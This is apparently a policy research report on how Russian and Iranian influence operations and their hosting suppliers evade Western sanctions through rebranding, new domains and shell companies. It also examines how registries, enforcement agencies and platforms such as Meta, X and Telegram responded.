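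The EU listed Tigerweb and its founder, Yevgeni Shevchenko, in 2025, but Tigerweb's sites kept publishing under the same name. On 3 February 2026, twenty of them carried a story that President Zelensky had told the Belgian prime minister, Bart De Wever, in a call that the situation at the front was "catastrophic". The story came from the website of Radio Prima, a local Belgian entertainment station that rarely covers politics. No other Belgian or Ukrainian outlet reported the call, and DFRLab thinks it probably never happened.

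DFRLab does not compare the network's output before and after the listing, so Tigerweb may have lost something. It probably did not lose much, because the company works from Crimea, its software does most of the publishing, and its content is free.

The network's reach is also uncertain. DFRLab cites an estimate by Spravdi that Russian information operations produce 63% of the content about Ukraine that originates outside the country. That is a share of items published, so a network that posts one report in dozens of languages will dominate the count even if few people read it. The network's pages could also reach people indirectly, through chatbots that use them as sources.

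### The Czech successor and three other cases

Sputnik Czechia's successor is the best-documented example of what an outlet can lose. When the EU ban took effect, Sputnik Czechia told its readers to follow a new Telegram channel, neČT24, which opened on 15 March 2022. A website, 42TČen, followed, on a .cz domain registered to "Jiří Novák". Czech journalists looked for Novák at the registered address and found nobody. In August 2023 the .cz registry blocked the domain because the owner had not supplied enough information. According to DFRLab's *How Sputnik Czechia’s successor adapted to circumvent sanctions* (2026), the site moved to a .com domain, registered in Serbia and hosted in Bulgaria.

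For most of 2023 the website published about 225 stories a month. The number began to fall in October, two months after the site lost its domain, and was below 30 by January 2024. The editors had largely stopped copying Russian news and begun to interview Czech and Slovak politicians and commentators. DFRLab suggests they did this to give the Czech authorities less reason to interfere. Of the 777 articles published from January 2024 to February 2026, only ten cited Russian sources.

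On the UN researchers' scale this could count as a real constraint, because the outlet changed its strategy and cut its output by almost nine-tenths. But it may not have lost influence. Since 2025 it has run 154 stories with representatives of the far-right SPD, which joined the governing coalition in November 2025. Its Telegram channel has more than 33,000 subscribers, and other channels forward its posts more often than they used to, although the channel publishes less than half as much as at its peak in July 2022. A registry's rule about customer data also contributed to the loss of the domain, which involved no bank or asset freeze.

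The Russian media company Rybar opened an additional outlet, REST, in June 2025, ahead of Moldova's parliamentary election that September, and kept running its own Telegram channel, which had over a million subscribers. By then the EU had sanctioned Rybar's co-founder, Mikhail Zvinchuk, but Britain did not list the company until December. One REST video received more than three million views on TikTok through reposts, according to DFRLab's *Sanctioned Russian actor linked to new media outlet targeting Moldova* (2025). An outlet with no readers of its own can thus reach people quickly if others spread its material, though the figure does not measure how many of the viewers were Moldovan.

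Moldova's security service closed the website of Gagauznews, a pro-Russian outlet, in February 2022, but the outlet's Telegram channel kept running. DFRLab's *Gagauznews rebrands to launder sanctioned content into Moldova* (2026) reports that Meta and TikTok later removed some of its accounts, and that the operators began using the name Media Pulse Moldova on several platforms in August 2025. The network has about 28,000 followers. Neither the closure nor the removals were financial sanctions, so the case shows how an outlet survives blocking but not how it copes with an asset freeze.

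The SDA's new vehicle, Caspian 2030, is an ordinary legal entity with a Moscow address. The second and third digits of its Russian registration number show that it was registered in 2025, after Britain had listed the SDA. The SDA may have wanted an unsanctioned name for contracts, or it may equally have wanted a separate organisation for its work in former Soviet countries, which is the purpose the UK Government ascribes to Caspian 2030.

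| Listed or blocked | First sign of the replacement | Replacement listed | Known loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net Peygard Samavat: US, February 2019 | Emennet Pasargad, by the 2020 election operation | US, 18 November 2021 | Its name |
| Emennet Pasargad: US, 18 November 2021 | Aria Sepehr Ayandehsazan, mid-2024 | No separate listing known | None known |
| Golos: UK, 9 December 2025 | Govorit at govorit.eu, January 2026 | UK, 11 May 2026 | Its brand, and three to eight weeks of regular publishing |
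| Govorit: UK, 11 May 2026 | govorit.tv, 12 May 2026 | Same outlet, but the entry gives only the old address | One domain |
| Euromore: UK, 9 December 2025 | Euroview, by mid-April 2026 | EU, 21 April 2026; UK, 11 May 2026 | Its brand and the content of its old site |
| RT: EU broadcasting ban, March 2022 | swentr.site, 6 March 2022 | Not needed, since the ban covers mirrors | Search results and part of its web traffic |
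| Sputnik Czechia: EU broadcasting ban, March 2022 | neČT24, 15 March 2022 | No listing known | The successor's .cz domain and most of its website output |
| Tigerweb (Pravda network): EU, 2025 | None; it kept its name | Not applicable | None known |
| Mikhail Zvinchuk of Rybar: EU, 2023 | REST, 20 June 2025 | No listing known | None known |
| Gagauznews: closed by Moldova, February 2022 | Media Pulse Moldova, August 2025 | No listing known | Its website and some social media accounts |
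| SDA: UK, October 2024 | Caspian 2030, registered in 2025 | UK, 11 May 2026 | None known |

Researchers or officials noticed these cases because the operator came back. An outlet that closed for good after a listing would attract much less attention, so the table probably makes sanctions look weaker than they are. But it also leaves out successors that nobody has recognised, which has the opposite effect.

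### Why the law arrives late

If the SDA controls Caspian 2030, Britain's ownership and control rules froze the new organisation's assets as soon as it existed. But a bank could hardly have known this before May 2026, when Britain published the connection along with two registration numbers and a street address. Those details let a bank recognise Caspian 2030 even if it changes its name again.

The rules are much harder to apply to a website whose owner is unknown. The registered holder of REST's domain is a company in Saint Kitts and Nevis that registers addresses for customers who want to stay anonymous. DFRLab connected REST to Rybar mainly because someone had left the path of a folder called "Rybar" in several image files. Investigators also found the same file-transfer settings on REST's and Rybar's servers. Only 12 of the 26,483 Russian sites at the hosting provider had these settings,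 but one was a women's forum, so the match is weaker evidence than the folder path. A registrar's routine customer check would not find either clue.

Officials can add an alias to an existing entry by showing that the old and new names belong to the same party, without having to show new wrongdoing. This works best for a company like Emennet Pasargad, which was listed twice, 33 months apart. Officials could have added its new name at any time after they learned of it. Aliases work less well for web addresses, which can change faster than a sanctions list. Govorit changed its domain in a day, while the EU's entry for Euromore needed the agreement of all the member states.

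Listing a successor separately takes the longest because officials have to find the outlet, gather evidence and set out their reasons. Grouping names into packages may add to the delay. Britain listed Euroview and Govorit as part of a package of 85 names, most of them SDA employees or people and organisations involved in deporting Ukrainian children. Govorit had been publishing openly since January, so waiting for the rest of the package may have delayed its listing by weeks, though the government hasn't explained the timing.

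The EU's broadcasting ban deals with new addresses more directly. According to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), it covers any new domain that a banned outlet "in substance" runs or controls, or uses to get around the ban, so RT gains no legal protection by using swentr.site. The ban also binds search engines, social networks and hosting companies. However, someone still has to find each new address and report it to internet providers. The Commission points to lists kept by regulators in Lithuania, Austria, Estonia and Denmark, but describes them as incomplete. DFRLab blames uneven enforcement by member states for much of the banned content that remains accessible.

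It also took years to settle who has to obey the ban. German prosecutors charged three people who had posted RT videos on a free website funded by donations. The ban binds "operators", and the court in Saarbrücken was unsure whether the word covered people who weren't running a business. The Advocate General advising the EU's top court warned that if it didn't, propagandists could escape the ban by relying on donations or keeping their income low (summarised in Lester (2026), *Advocate General Norkus opinion on meaning of “operator” in Reg 833 broadcast*).

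The Court of Justice of the European Union agreed on 2 July 2026, ruling that an operator is anyone directly or indirectly responsible for making the banned content available, whether or not they are paid and regardless of how much they post or for how long (*The prohibition on broadcasting content from the channel Russia Today applies also*, 2026). Global Sanctions' *European Court of Justice interprets ‘operator’ in Russia Reg 833 broadcast prohibition* (2026) notes that the judges disagreed with the Commission's guidance, which the Commission rewrote two weeks later, more than four years after the ban began.

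The judgment makes it much riskier to republish RT from inside the EU. It has little effect on Tigerweb, whose staff are in Crimea, but European companies that help its sites carry banned material may be breaking the law. The Commission takes a similar view of the asset freeze. It argues that content is an "economic resource" because it can earn money from advertising, and that nobody may host or show a listed party's content, even for free. If the courts accept this, a freeze on an outlet would work almost like a broadcasting ban. But the judges have just rejected the Commission's reading of another part of the same rules.

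### What a new name leaves behind

An outlet that wants to keep its readers has to tell them where it has moved, which lets investigators find it too. Sputnik Czechia announced its new Telegram channel, Euromore's old address pointed to Euroview, and RT advertised its mirrors from official accounts, so the German Marshall Fund could count them. REST hid its origin and had to start without followers. Accounts for hire in Africa helped promote it, according to Reset Tech research cited by DFRLab. If Rybar, a Russian military blogger, paid for this help, the money was a cost of secrecy. That cost would have been the same without sanctions if Moldovans were going to distrust a Russian military blogger anyway.

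Businesses that sell to other businesses have more to lose. RT's Berlin-based video agency, Ruptly, supplied footage to news companies, including some respected ones. It lost many staff in the months after the 2022 invasion and filed for bankruptcy in 2024. The European Correspondent's *When your propaganda station gets banned* reports that a similar agency called Viory now operates from Abu Dhabi under a former head of Ruptly. Viory presents itself as a news agency for the "Global South". A new name could not bring back Ruptly's Berlin staff or its European broadcast customers. Many of these staff and customers might have left over the invasion even without sanctions, but the case shows that a company can lose a market it spent years building.

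The false newspapers of Storm-1516 are at the other extreme, because their readers arrive from social media posts and have no loyalty to the site. Golos and Euromore fall in between. They had regular followers on Telegram and Facebook as well as on the web, but nobody has published figures on how many moved to Govorit and Euroview.

AI does not seem to have made these returns faster. RT set up swentr.site within days in March 2022, eight months before the release of ChatGPT, and Emennet Pasargad changed its name even earlier. Buying a domain takes minutes with or without a language model. Govorit could move overnight because it already had its articles and needed only a new domain.

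AI could save more time for an outlet that starts from nothing. Some of REST's image files date from 11 April 2025, so somebody was preparing material ten weeks before the outlet registered its domain. A model could fill such a site in an afternoon, but it would not supply readers or the interviews with Czech politicians that 42TČen relies on.

Automated translation probably helps republishers the most. It lets the Pravda network serve dozens of countries without hiring translators in each, and a translated report with no credit is harder to trace to a banned source. neČT24 uses a simpler method, posting videos from RT and RIA Novosti without naming or linking to them. A search of its text finds no mention of either outlet, so an analyst has to watch the clips. DFRLab expects AI tools to speed up that work, which would help regulators find banned material that no longer carries its original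 name.

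## Hosting firms and domain sellers as targets

A web hosting company has more to lose from sanctions than an outlet such as Govorit, which could move overnight. The host may keep servers in Amsterdam, collect monthly fees from customers across Europe and pay a carrier (a larger network) to connect it to the rest of the internet. Sanctions could cut it off from its servers, customers and carrier even if its owners never left Russia. They could also disrupt several campaigns at once, because a hosting company usually has many customers.

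Governments can put pressure on suppliers in two ways. They can put the supplier itself on a sanctions list, as they have done with some "bulletproof" hosts, which ignore complaints and police inquiries about their customers. Or they can enforce the existing ban on serving a listed operator. Enforcement suits ordinary companies that don't know whom they are serving, because a listing could ruin such a company over one bad customer when a phone call might be enough to get that customer dropped.

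### The route to a fake Spiegel article

In June 2024, hundreds of accounts on X spread a link to a forged Der Spiegel article claiming that Germany had frozen pensions to pay for weapons for Ukraine. In *Inside Doppelganger*, Bernhard, Hock and Thust traced what happened when a reader clicked on the link. They used an analysis by Qurium, a Swedish digital forensics organisation, and questioned the companies involved. When they published in July 2024, the SDA had been under EU sanctions for a year.

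| Stage | What it did | Companies involved | What they told the journalists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throwaway links | Thousands of domains, which bots posted until the platforms blocked them | TNSecurity and Netshield, registered in Britain; the German carrier aurologic | TNSecurity did not reply; Netshield said it had deleted some domains, but others stayed online; aurologic knew of no customer supporting the campaign |
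| Relay | About a tenth as many domains, which only forwarded visitors | Mainly Liber Systems (UK) and BL Networks (US) | Liber Systems' lawyers said it only rented out servers and was not involved in its customers' business |
| Location check | Four domains, which sent Germans to the fake article and everyone else to a random site | Hetzner's Finnish subsidiary; Apliteni, the Estonian maker of the software | Hetzner said its customer was not under sanctions and that it would act if the allegations proved true; Apliteni did not answer |
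| Fake newspapers | The cloned sites themselves | Shinjiru in Malaysia; a Singapore subsidiary of Lithuania's Hostinger | Shinjiru did not answer; Hostinger saw no sign of the sites on its servers and asked for more information |

All the links ran through the same four domains, which a single customer hosted on Hetzner's servers in Finland. Blocking that customer would have stopped the whole system, though the journalists thought the operators would soon find another route.

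EU law already barred these European companies from supplying the SDA, even indirectly, but the SDA's name was probably not on the contracts. Joseph Hofmann, who runs aurologic, checked the link during the interview and was surprised to find that the traffic passed through his network. He still wanted to hear from the authorities before acting, saying he could "kick everyone out" but would then have no sales.

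The authorities could have written to him, because officials in at least two EU countries had received an early version of Qurium's analysis that spring. When the journalists asked about possible sanctions breaches, authorities in some countries, including Finland, referred them to one another, and the Estonian agency responsible for enforcement had not yet looked closely at the system.

The British companies were weak targets for a different reason. TNSecurity, whose registered owner was 18, had its address at a London office building where more than 5,000 companies are registered and a "virtual office" costs about £40 a year. Britain could have frozen TNSecurity's assets, but the company may have had few in the country beyond its registration.

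After this exposure, the European companies gradually stopped serving the campaign, according to The Insider's *German investigative journalists confirm Doppelgänger bot network's digital trails lead to Russian*. Bavaria's domestic intelligence agency also obtained data from hosting companies and from the campaign's account with the Estonian software. Many of the addresses the operators had used to manage their Facebook campaigns belonged to Voentelecom, a Russian military telecoms company. Investigators can therefore get evidence from a European supplier that they would be unlikely to get from a Malaysian one, which is a reason to collect the records before cutting the customer off.

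The cutoffs did not last, and the SDA still had suppliers in the EU in 2026, according to Colley.

### The domains that the United States seized

Registries and registrars are also suppliers, and a US court can order the American company that runs .com to hand over a domain. On 4 September 2024, the Justice Department announced that it was seizing 32 domains the SDA had used. They included the domain of Reliable Recent News (RRN), the campaign's own main website, which published in ten languages. DFRLab's *the Russian influence operations targeting the 2024 US elections* shows that RRN's homepage displayed a US government notice the next day.

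The Justice Department relied partly on sanctions to seize the campaign's domains. The United States had sanctioned the SDA that March, so American companies could no longer lawfully sell it domains, and prosecutors treated the payments for those domains as money laundering in support of a sanctions breach. They also accused the campaign of infringing newspapers' trademarks. Trademark law might have been enough to seize a cloned newspaper's domain without sanctions, but it would have been harder to use against RRN, the campaign's own brand.

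New sites appeared within weeks. The Insider reports that the campaign registered several of them through a German company that same September. RRN must also have come back, since it went offline again on 7 November, around the time the German company removed the sites that CORRECTIV had asked about. At around $10 per domain, the SDA could have replaced all 32 for about $320.

DomainTools found that the network buys domains in batches, with one wave in late 2024. When it loses an address, it often keeps the name and changes the ending, so that readers can still recognise it. RRN later moved to a Turkish ending, .com.tr, which no American company runs. The seizure probably hurt the SDA more through dead links than through lost domain fees, since every link to a seized address in old posts stopped working.

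### Aeza and the companies that replaced it

Qurium placed Aeza, a hosting company in St Petersburg, at the centre of the network of hosts behind the SDA's throwaway links. Aeza claimed to own about 40,000 servers in 2024 and advertised on a Russian hacker forum. It looked like a much better target than the SDA because it had offshoots in Britain and sold its services abroad.

The United States sanctioned the hosting company Aeza on 1 July 2025, along with affiliated companies and four people. The security company Silent Push describes the grounds as ransomware, data theft and drug sales on the darknet, while The Insider's *U.S. sanctions AEZA Group for supporting pro-Kremlin disinformation network Doppelgänger* emphasises the influence work. Officials have more grounds to sanction a host that serves both criminals and influence campaigns than to sanction a propaganda contractor.

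Silent Push soon saw part of Aeza's infrastructure move to another network. The law firm Willkie (2025) reports that on 19 November the United States listed Hypercore, a British company it called Aeza's front. The United States also listed a company in Serbia and another in Uzbekistan. Digital Watch's *Trilateral sanctions target Media Land for supporting ransomware groups* says Aeza had used the overseas firms to conceal its activity and set up technical infrastructure.

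Britain listed Aeza itself on the same day, 141 days after the United States. A UK government notice puts Aeza under the Russia sanctions, whereas Media Land, a host Britain listed that day for helping ransomware gangs, is under the cyber sanctions. British companies with no American connection could lawfully have dealt with Aeza during those 141 days. British ministers could have avoided this gap by using their urgent procedure to copy the American listing.

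Nobody has published how much the moves cost Aeza. Any trouble the company had in 2025 may also have come from the detention of its chief executive and two employees, which a Moscow court ordered in April, about three months before the United States sanctioned it.

### Stark Industries and the leaked listing

The Moldovan brothers Ivan and Iurie Neculiti registered Stark Industries Solutions in Britain on 10 February 2022, two weeks before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. CORRECTIV's *Hacks and propaganda* (2024) found that Stark was probably a shell for their main company, PQ Hosting, and that it rented out space on Dutch servers from €5.99 a month. Customers used Stark's network to host sites connected to RRN and to flood European government websites with traffic.

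The EU listed Stark and both brothers on 20 May 2025. But a hosting company's valuable property includes its blocks of internet addresses, and Stark had already begun to move these. The blocks are entries in a database kept by RIPE NCC, the registry for Europe and the Middle East, so outsiders can see when they change hands. Recorded Future's *One Step Ahead* (2025) used these records to reconstruct the move:

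- On 13 April, Stark transferred most of a group of Russian address blocks to UFO Hosting, a Moscow company that was less than two months old.
- On 8 May, RFE/RL's Moldovan service reported from a leaked EU document that the brothers were about to be listed.
- On 13 May, a new entry appeared in the registry for PQ Hosting Plus, a Moldovan company, and by 16 May this company held the number that identified Stark's main network.
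- On 29 May, nine days after the listing, PQ Hosting announced that it had become THE.Hosting, under new owners.
- Over the following weeks, former Stark address blocks moved to WorkTitans, a Dutch company that presented itself as a recruitment firm.

The leak gave the brothers 12 days' warning, but the April transfers came almost a month before it. They may have heard about the listing earlier or wanted to separate their Russian business for another reason. Even without the leak, EU governments would struggle to surprise a target, since all 27 must agree on each name.

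Recorded Future concluded that the listing was "largely ineffective" and that leaving out PQ Hosting may have been a critical gap. KrebsOnSecurity says the EU did list PQ Hosting, but the entry Recorded Future reproduces names only Stark and the brothers, and gives PQ Hosting's web address as one of Stark's. As with Emennet Pasargad, the freeze did not depend on the company's name, but a supplier searching the list for "PQ Hosting Plus" or "WorkTitans" would have found neither.

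The EU also omitted MIRhosting, a Dutch company that KrebsOnSecurity had identified in 2024 as one of Stark's two main connections to the internet. Every Dutch company has to obey the freeze, so MIRhosting was barred from serving Stark even without being listed, but somebody had to check whether it complied.

The security company ELLIO runs decoy computers that record attempts to break into them. Its *Sanctioned, Seized, Still Scanning* shows that break-in attempts from Stark's old network continued through the summer of 2025 and died away by November. THE.Hosting's network had taken over by then, with more than two million attempts a month in November and December. The new brand appeared in nine days, but the technical move took months, and the service kept running throughout.

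These figures measure hacking and don't show whether the brothers still earned anything from it. PQ Hosting (2026) announced in March that it had been forced out of the European market, and blamed cyberattacks and hostile press coverage. The announcement is hard to trust, because the company had declared ten months earlier that it no longer existed. But if the brothers did give up their European business, the listing may have cost them a great deal while making little difference to their customers.

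### The Dutch arrests

On 18 May 2026 the Dutch financial crime agency, FIOD, arrested Youssef Zinad, the owner of WorkTitans, and Andrey Nesterenko, the founder of MIRhosting. Investigators searched three businesses and two data centres and seized more than 800 servers. Willkie's *Dutch authorities arrest two men suspected of violating Russia sanctions* (2026) explains that FIOD suspects the men of making economic resources available to parties under EU sanctions, an offence under the Dutch Sanctions Act of 1977. FIOD believes that WorkTitans was a front for the sanctioned company and that MIRhosting connected WorkTitans' servers to the internet.

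The listing did not interrupt Stark's service, but investigators based their case on it a year later. Before 20 May 2025, a Dutch company could legally rent equipment to the Neculiti brothers, but after that date it was a crime to supply them, directly or through someone else. Prosecutors therefore don't have to prove that either suspect took part in a cyberattack or knew what was on a particular server, but they must connect the service to the listed parties.

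Nesterenko denies the accusation. He told KrebsOnSecurity (2026) that WorkTitans had received the equipment and customers before the sanctions, and that the rebranding was not an attempt to evade them. He also told the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant he ended all services to the brothers when the listing took effect. The registry shows address blocks moving to WorkTitans only from 29 May, after the listing, but it does not record who owned the servers or received the customers' fees. WorkTitans was free to run the business if the sale was genuine, but if the brothers stayed in control, the date of the transfer would not make the later service lawful.

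Zinad has not commented publicly. His earlier relationship with Nesterenko is also in dispute. KrebsOnSecurity found that Zinad had a MIRhosting email address and that Nesterenko had introduced him as part of the company's legal team. Nesterenko says Zinad was never an employee and only did some work for MIRhosting as an outside contractor.

MIRhosting says it supplied WorkTitans only with space, power and a network connection, and had no access to its customers' data, according to The Record's *Dutch authorities arrest men suspected of providing infrastructure for Russian cyber operations* (2026). It suspended those services after de Volkskrant reported that pro-Russian hackers had heavily used the two companies' networks to attack Danish government bodies in November 2025. In June, MIRhosting published a review of its traffic, which found 4,468 signs of such attacks in October and November,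 all aimed at addresses on its network and none coming from it. Nobody has independently verified the review. Even if it is accurate, it concerns only the claim about Denmark, not the suspicion that the company served a listed party.

The Next Web's *Dutch police seized 800 servers used by Russian hackers to attack Europe* (2026) reports that the investigation was still open in June 2026 and that neither Nesterenko nor MIRhosting had been convicted of anything.

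The raid did not shut the network down. ELLIO recorded break-in attempts from about 20 of THE.Hosting's addresses on the day of the raid and from 32 two days later. But by 26 May, roughly a third of the address ranges ELLIO had seen the network use in the previous 90 days had disappeared from the internet, and none had come back under another network's number. The listing alone caused a smaller visible loss. No comparable count exists for propaganda sites, so it is unclear how much the raid affected any influence campaign.

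### Innocent customers and neutral registries

After the raid, THE.Hosting told customers that the data on their seized servers could not be recovered. PQ Hosting claimed to have more than 150,000 clients worldwide, and even if that number is inflated, most of them probably had nothing to do with Russian intelligence. Nesterenko argues that closing a legitimate company will not stop cybercrime but will harm many innocent people.

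This objection applies more strongly to a seizure than to a listing. A listing is public, so a customer who notices it can copy their files and leave, and a government can license a short period to do this. Police can't announce a raid in advance without giving suspects time to wipe the servers. They could reduce the harm by returning copies of files to customers they don't suspect, although sorting through 800 servers would take a long time.

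PQ Hosting also argues that hosts should be neutral and should have to act only after an official notice. It says that they can't read encrypted traffic and that European privacy law forbids them to monitor customers' content in advance. This is a reasonable defence for a carrier that handles traffic from thousands of companies. It is weaker for a host that has been told about a fake newspaper, because the host can look at a public website like anyone else. The better test is what the company did after it learned of the problem. The anti-abuse organisation Spamhaus said that aurologic had not responded to dozens of reports about TNSecurity, while Hofmann said that his company had contacted Spamhaus many times.

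Neutrality matters most for the registries. Recorded Future thinks sanctions on companies like Stark won't work unless RIPE NCC intervenes, because a host that controls its own address blocks can pass them from one company to the next. But networks worldwide rely on the registry to show who holds which addresses. If it deleted entries whenever a government asked, some countries might stop trusting it and keep their own records, and two networks could then claim the same addresses.

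Refusing to record transfers by a listed company would be a milder step, since its existing customers would stay online. But it would not have stopped Stark, which made its early transfers before the EU listed it. The later transfers came from PQ Hosting Plus, a new company that was not on the list. To block those, the registry would have had to work out for itself that the brothers controlled the new company.

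### Hosts that Western law cannot reach

The cloned newspapers of 2024 were already hosted in Malaysia and Singapore, the SDA's more recent publishing system ran from Russia, and the Center for Geopolitical Expertise had its own AI server. These operations could continue even if Europe and the United States closed every complicit host on their territory.

Prosecutors also have little power over hosts abroad. In July 2026 the United States unsealed charges against three people accused of owning and running Media Land. They live in St Petersburg, and Сизов (2026), in *США звинувачують російських «куленепробивних» веб-хостерів у кібератаках*, considers their arrest unlikely. The Dutch authorities could arrest their suspects because both men lived in the Netherlands.

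Cian Heasley of the British security company Acumen Cyber told Bloomberg that Russian hackers depend on Western hardware more than they like to admit. They need fast connections close to their targets, and traffic from a Dutch address attracts less suspicion than traffic from Moscow. A propaganda site needs much less capacity, and a German reader can open a page hosted in Malaysia almost as easily as one hosted in Frankfurt. The SDA used European companies mainly to disguise its links from platforms that would otherwise block them. Losing those companies would make its sites harder to promote but would not take them offline.

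## Platforms and AI companies: do takedowns and sanctions reinforce each other?

Even when a forged Spiegel article is hosted on a Malaysian server, many of its readers reach it through a platform such as Facebook or X. The largest platforms can't escape sanctions law by moving abroad, as a small hosting company might, because they sell adverts in Europe and America and have subsidiaries there. They can also afford to check who their customers are. They should therefore be the suppliers best able to cut off a listed contractor.

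### What a listing requires of a platform

The clearest sanctions breaches involve money, such as paying a listed party or selling it an advert. Free accounts are harder to classify because it is disputed whether they count as a thing of value.

The European Commission's guidance treats hosting a listed party's content as a breach of the asset freeze. The broadcasting ban on RT and Sputnik goes further. Two days after the ban took effect in March 2022, the European Commission (2022) emailed technology companies to say that it expected search engines to remove the two outlets from results shown in the EU. It expected social networks to suspend the outlets' accounts and delete other people's posts that reproduced their content. Users could still write about RT in their own words, though the Commission conceded that such posts might be hard to distinguish from ones that reproduced RT's content.

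According to the email, its position was informal and non-binding. But the EU's top court took a similarly broad view in its July 2026 ruling on RT videos. As Global Sanctions explains, the court refused to exempt short broadcasts because people could otherwise show a banned programme in fragments. A 30-second clip on TikTok can therefore break the ban. The court did not decide whether a free account breaks an asset freeze.

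American law leaves more room for speech. OFAC's *Foreign Interference in U.S. Elections Sanctions Regulations* (2019) exempt personal messages that transfer nothing of value and finished "informational materials" such as films and publications. They do not exempt marketing services or help with creating new material. An American platform may therefore be allowed to carry a listed person's finished video but not to sell that person an advert for it. Most US sanctions programmes rest on the same statute, so they have similar protections, which OFAC's *FAQ 1190* describes.

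In 2024, the Treasury also settled a lawsuit over a foundation's political discussions with people under sanctions. The settlement allowed the discussions to proceed without authorisation. The law firm Curtis (2024) expects the case to matter for social media companies, although a settlement doesn't bind the courts in later cases.

| What the platform provides | Under EU law | Under US law |
|---|---|---|
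| An advert bought by a listed party | Very probably prohibited | Prohibited as a marketing service |
| A share of advertising income | Prohibited, since it gives the party funds | Prohibited, since it gives the party funds |
| A free account | Prohibited in the Commission's view; the courts have not settled it | Unsettled; probably lawful for messages and finished material |
| Another user's repost of a listed outlet's video | Prohibited if the outlet is under the broadcasting ban | Generally exempt |

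In the EU, the Digital Services Act (DSA) adds to these duties. It requires platforms to act promptly once they know about illegal content, and requires the largest ones to reduce the risk of spreading it. Terroille, Chystoforova and Nazari argue in *Sanctioned but Thriving* that content from listed outlets is illegal content, so a platform that ignores a report about it may breach both the DSA and sanctions law. However, different authorities enforce the two laws. Each member state enforces sanctions, and for most big platforms that means Ireland, where they have their European headquarters. Media regulators often have no role. After surveying 17 of them, the Ukrainian regulator concluded that sanctions do not directly oblige them to supervise a listed outlet's content, CEETV reported.

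According to Commission figures reported by Stieffatre, 99% of platforms' moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced their own terms and not the law. This helps against influence campaigns because a platform can remove an account for being fake without finding out that the SDA runs it, whereas it can enforce a listing only if it knows who the user is. But a platform can also relax its own terms whenever it likes, which it cannot do with a sanctions list.

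### The adverts that Meta sold to the SDA

The SDA's adverts are the best test of whether a platform will stop selling to a listed contractor, because they involve money and the contractor's own files record them. CheckFirst and its partners compared the SDA files leaked in 2024 with about 8,000 Doppelganger adverts researchers had collected from Meta's public ad library. Using software that recognises an image even after small changes, they matched 76 of the SDA's cartoons to 360 of the adverts. Other signs connect the remaining adverts to the campaign, but the cartoon matches are the strongest evidence.

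SDA artists finished two cartoons on 2 April 2024, less than two weeks after the United States sanctioned the agency. The next day Meta showed them in adverts that reached 11,295 and 9,202 accounts in France.

Meta doesn't publish what such adverts cost, so CheckFirst estimated it from 480 leaked screenshots of the SDA's advertising accounts from 2022, which showed an average price of $3.22 per thousand accounts reached. Applying that price to the later adverts' known audience gave about $331,000 for the period after the EU listing of July 2023, including about $138,000 after the US listing. The $331,000 corresponds to a reach of about 103 million accounts, counting an account once for each advert that reached it. The total could be too low, because the researchers looked only at France, Germany, Italy and Poland and won't have found every advert. It could also be too high or too low if Meta's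 prices changed after 2022.

The estimates show no drop in spending after the US listing. Spending averaged about $26,000 a month in the last quarter of 2023, $29,000 in the first quarter of 2024 and $32,000 from April to July. The European elections in June gave the SDA a reason to spend more, so the listing might have prevented a larger increase, but nothing in the files suggests that it did.

The minutes of an SDA meeting on 24 June 2024 show that the campaign's advertising was constrained. Staff reported that political advertising on Facebook had become impossible in Germany, although there were still "loopholes" in France, Italy and Poland. They said videos of cats were doing well, and discussed putting less politics into each advert and using pictures without links. Staff thought Facebook had banned political adverts, but CheckFirst knows of no such ban, so Meta had probably become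 better at detecting the campaign. CheckFirst's breakdown also places all the estimated spending before August 2024, although the search for adverts continued until October.

Meta's controls seem to have stopped the SDA's German adverts about 11 months after the EU listing. The listing may have encouraged Meta to improve those controls, but the minutes don't mention sanctions as the obstacle.

Checking names would not have been enough, because the SDA used at least 170 fake accounts in 2022 and invented advertisers such as "Prof. Abdullah Schulist". Yet Meta, which had been reporting publicly on the campaign since September 2022, also accepted adverts whose declared beneficiary was a full stop, a zero or the word "Fake". Such entries make it harder for Meta to argue that it had no reason to suspect a breach. The leak does not show how the SDA's payments got past the sanctions, which an investigator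 would want to know first.

### What happens when someone reports a listed account

In the summer of 2024, Terroille and colleagues reported accounts belonging to listed outlets and people to five platforms. On 3 December they checked which of those accounts a user in the EU could still open.

| Platform | Accounts of listed parties reported | Still accessible in December |
|---|---|---|
| Telegram | 37 | 37 |
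| X | 23 | 22 |
| Facebook | 21 | 9 |
| YouTube | 5 | 2 |
| TikTok | 33 | 0 |

Across all the services the researchers checked except TikTok, 83% of the reported accounts were still accessible. This figure measures how platforms respond to complaints, not the share of all listed parties' accounts that escape enforcement. The researchers searched each platform for only about a day and could find only accounts that it had not already blocked. Responses differed greatly between platforms, even though the same EU law applied to all five.

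Terroille and colleagues also found 370 previously unreported cases, including accounts that only reposted listed outlets' material. The law treats these reposters differently, requiring platforms to block the banned videos they share but not to close their accounts.

On 30 December 2024, two weeks after the audit came out, Telegram announced that it was blocking several Russian state outlets in the EU, citing the need to comply with laws such as the DSA. Science Feedback's *Telegram takes unprecedented step in blocking Russian media channels* described the blocking as incomplete. The EU had banned some of these outlets more than two years earlier, so the ban alone had not persuaded Telegram to act. The timing suggests that publicity or the threat of DSA enforcement did, though Telegram may have been preparing the step already.

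X was much less responsive. In July 2025 researchers used X's form for illegal content to report 125 posts they considered clear breaches of EU sanctions. X removed one in response. It never acknowledged 53 of the reports, and it answered seven within two minutes, which Science Feedback takes as a possible sign of automated review. Ten of the posts came from Doppelganger. X took down one of these as "Scams and Fraud" and declined to act on the other nine, but removed six of those nine within days. By then the operators had abandoned the accounts, which they typically use once.

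The speed of takedowns matters because, as Colley points out, most engagement with a post comes in its first few hours. A platform that takes a week to remove a Doppelganger post may comply with the law without reducing the SDA's readership.

TikTok has responded better to reports that had nothing to do with sanctions. Democracy Reporting International flagged 482 suspicious accounts to it around the German, Romanian and Polish elections of 2025, and TikTok removed 394 (82%) under its own terms. These accounts were different from those in the sanctions audits, so the rates aren't strictly comparable. Still, a platform that takes outside reports seriously seems to act on them with or without a sanctions listing.

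Newer audits look at money flowing the other way, from the platform to the listed party. What To Fix's *EU-Sanctioned Entities Monetizing on Facebook, YouTube, TikTok and X* (2026) examined 21 accounts, with 4.3 million followers in total, belonging to people under EU sanctions for influence work or to organisations they directly control. All four platforms had given some of these accounts access to tools for earning money, which requires an agreement and a check by the platform. Between January and April 2026, only X ended that access. In July, What To Fix's *Accounts linked to EU-sanctioned pro-Russian influence actors still appear to have access* (2026) reported that Meta had not ended access after a year of repeated notices.

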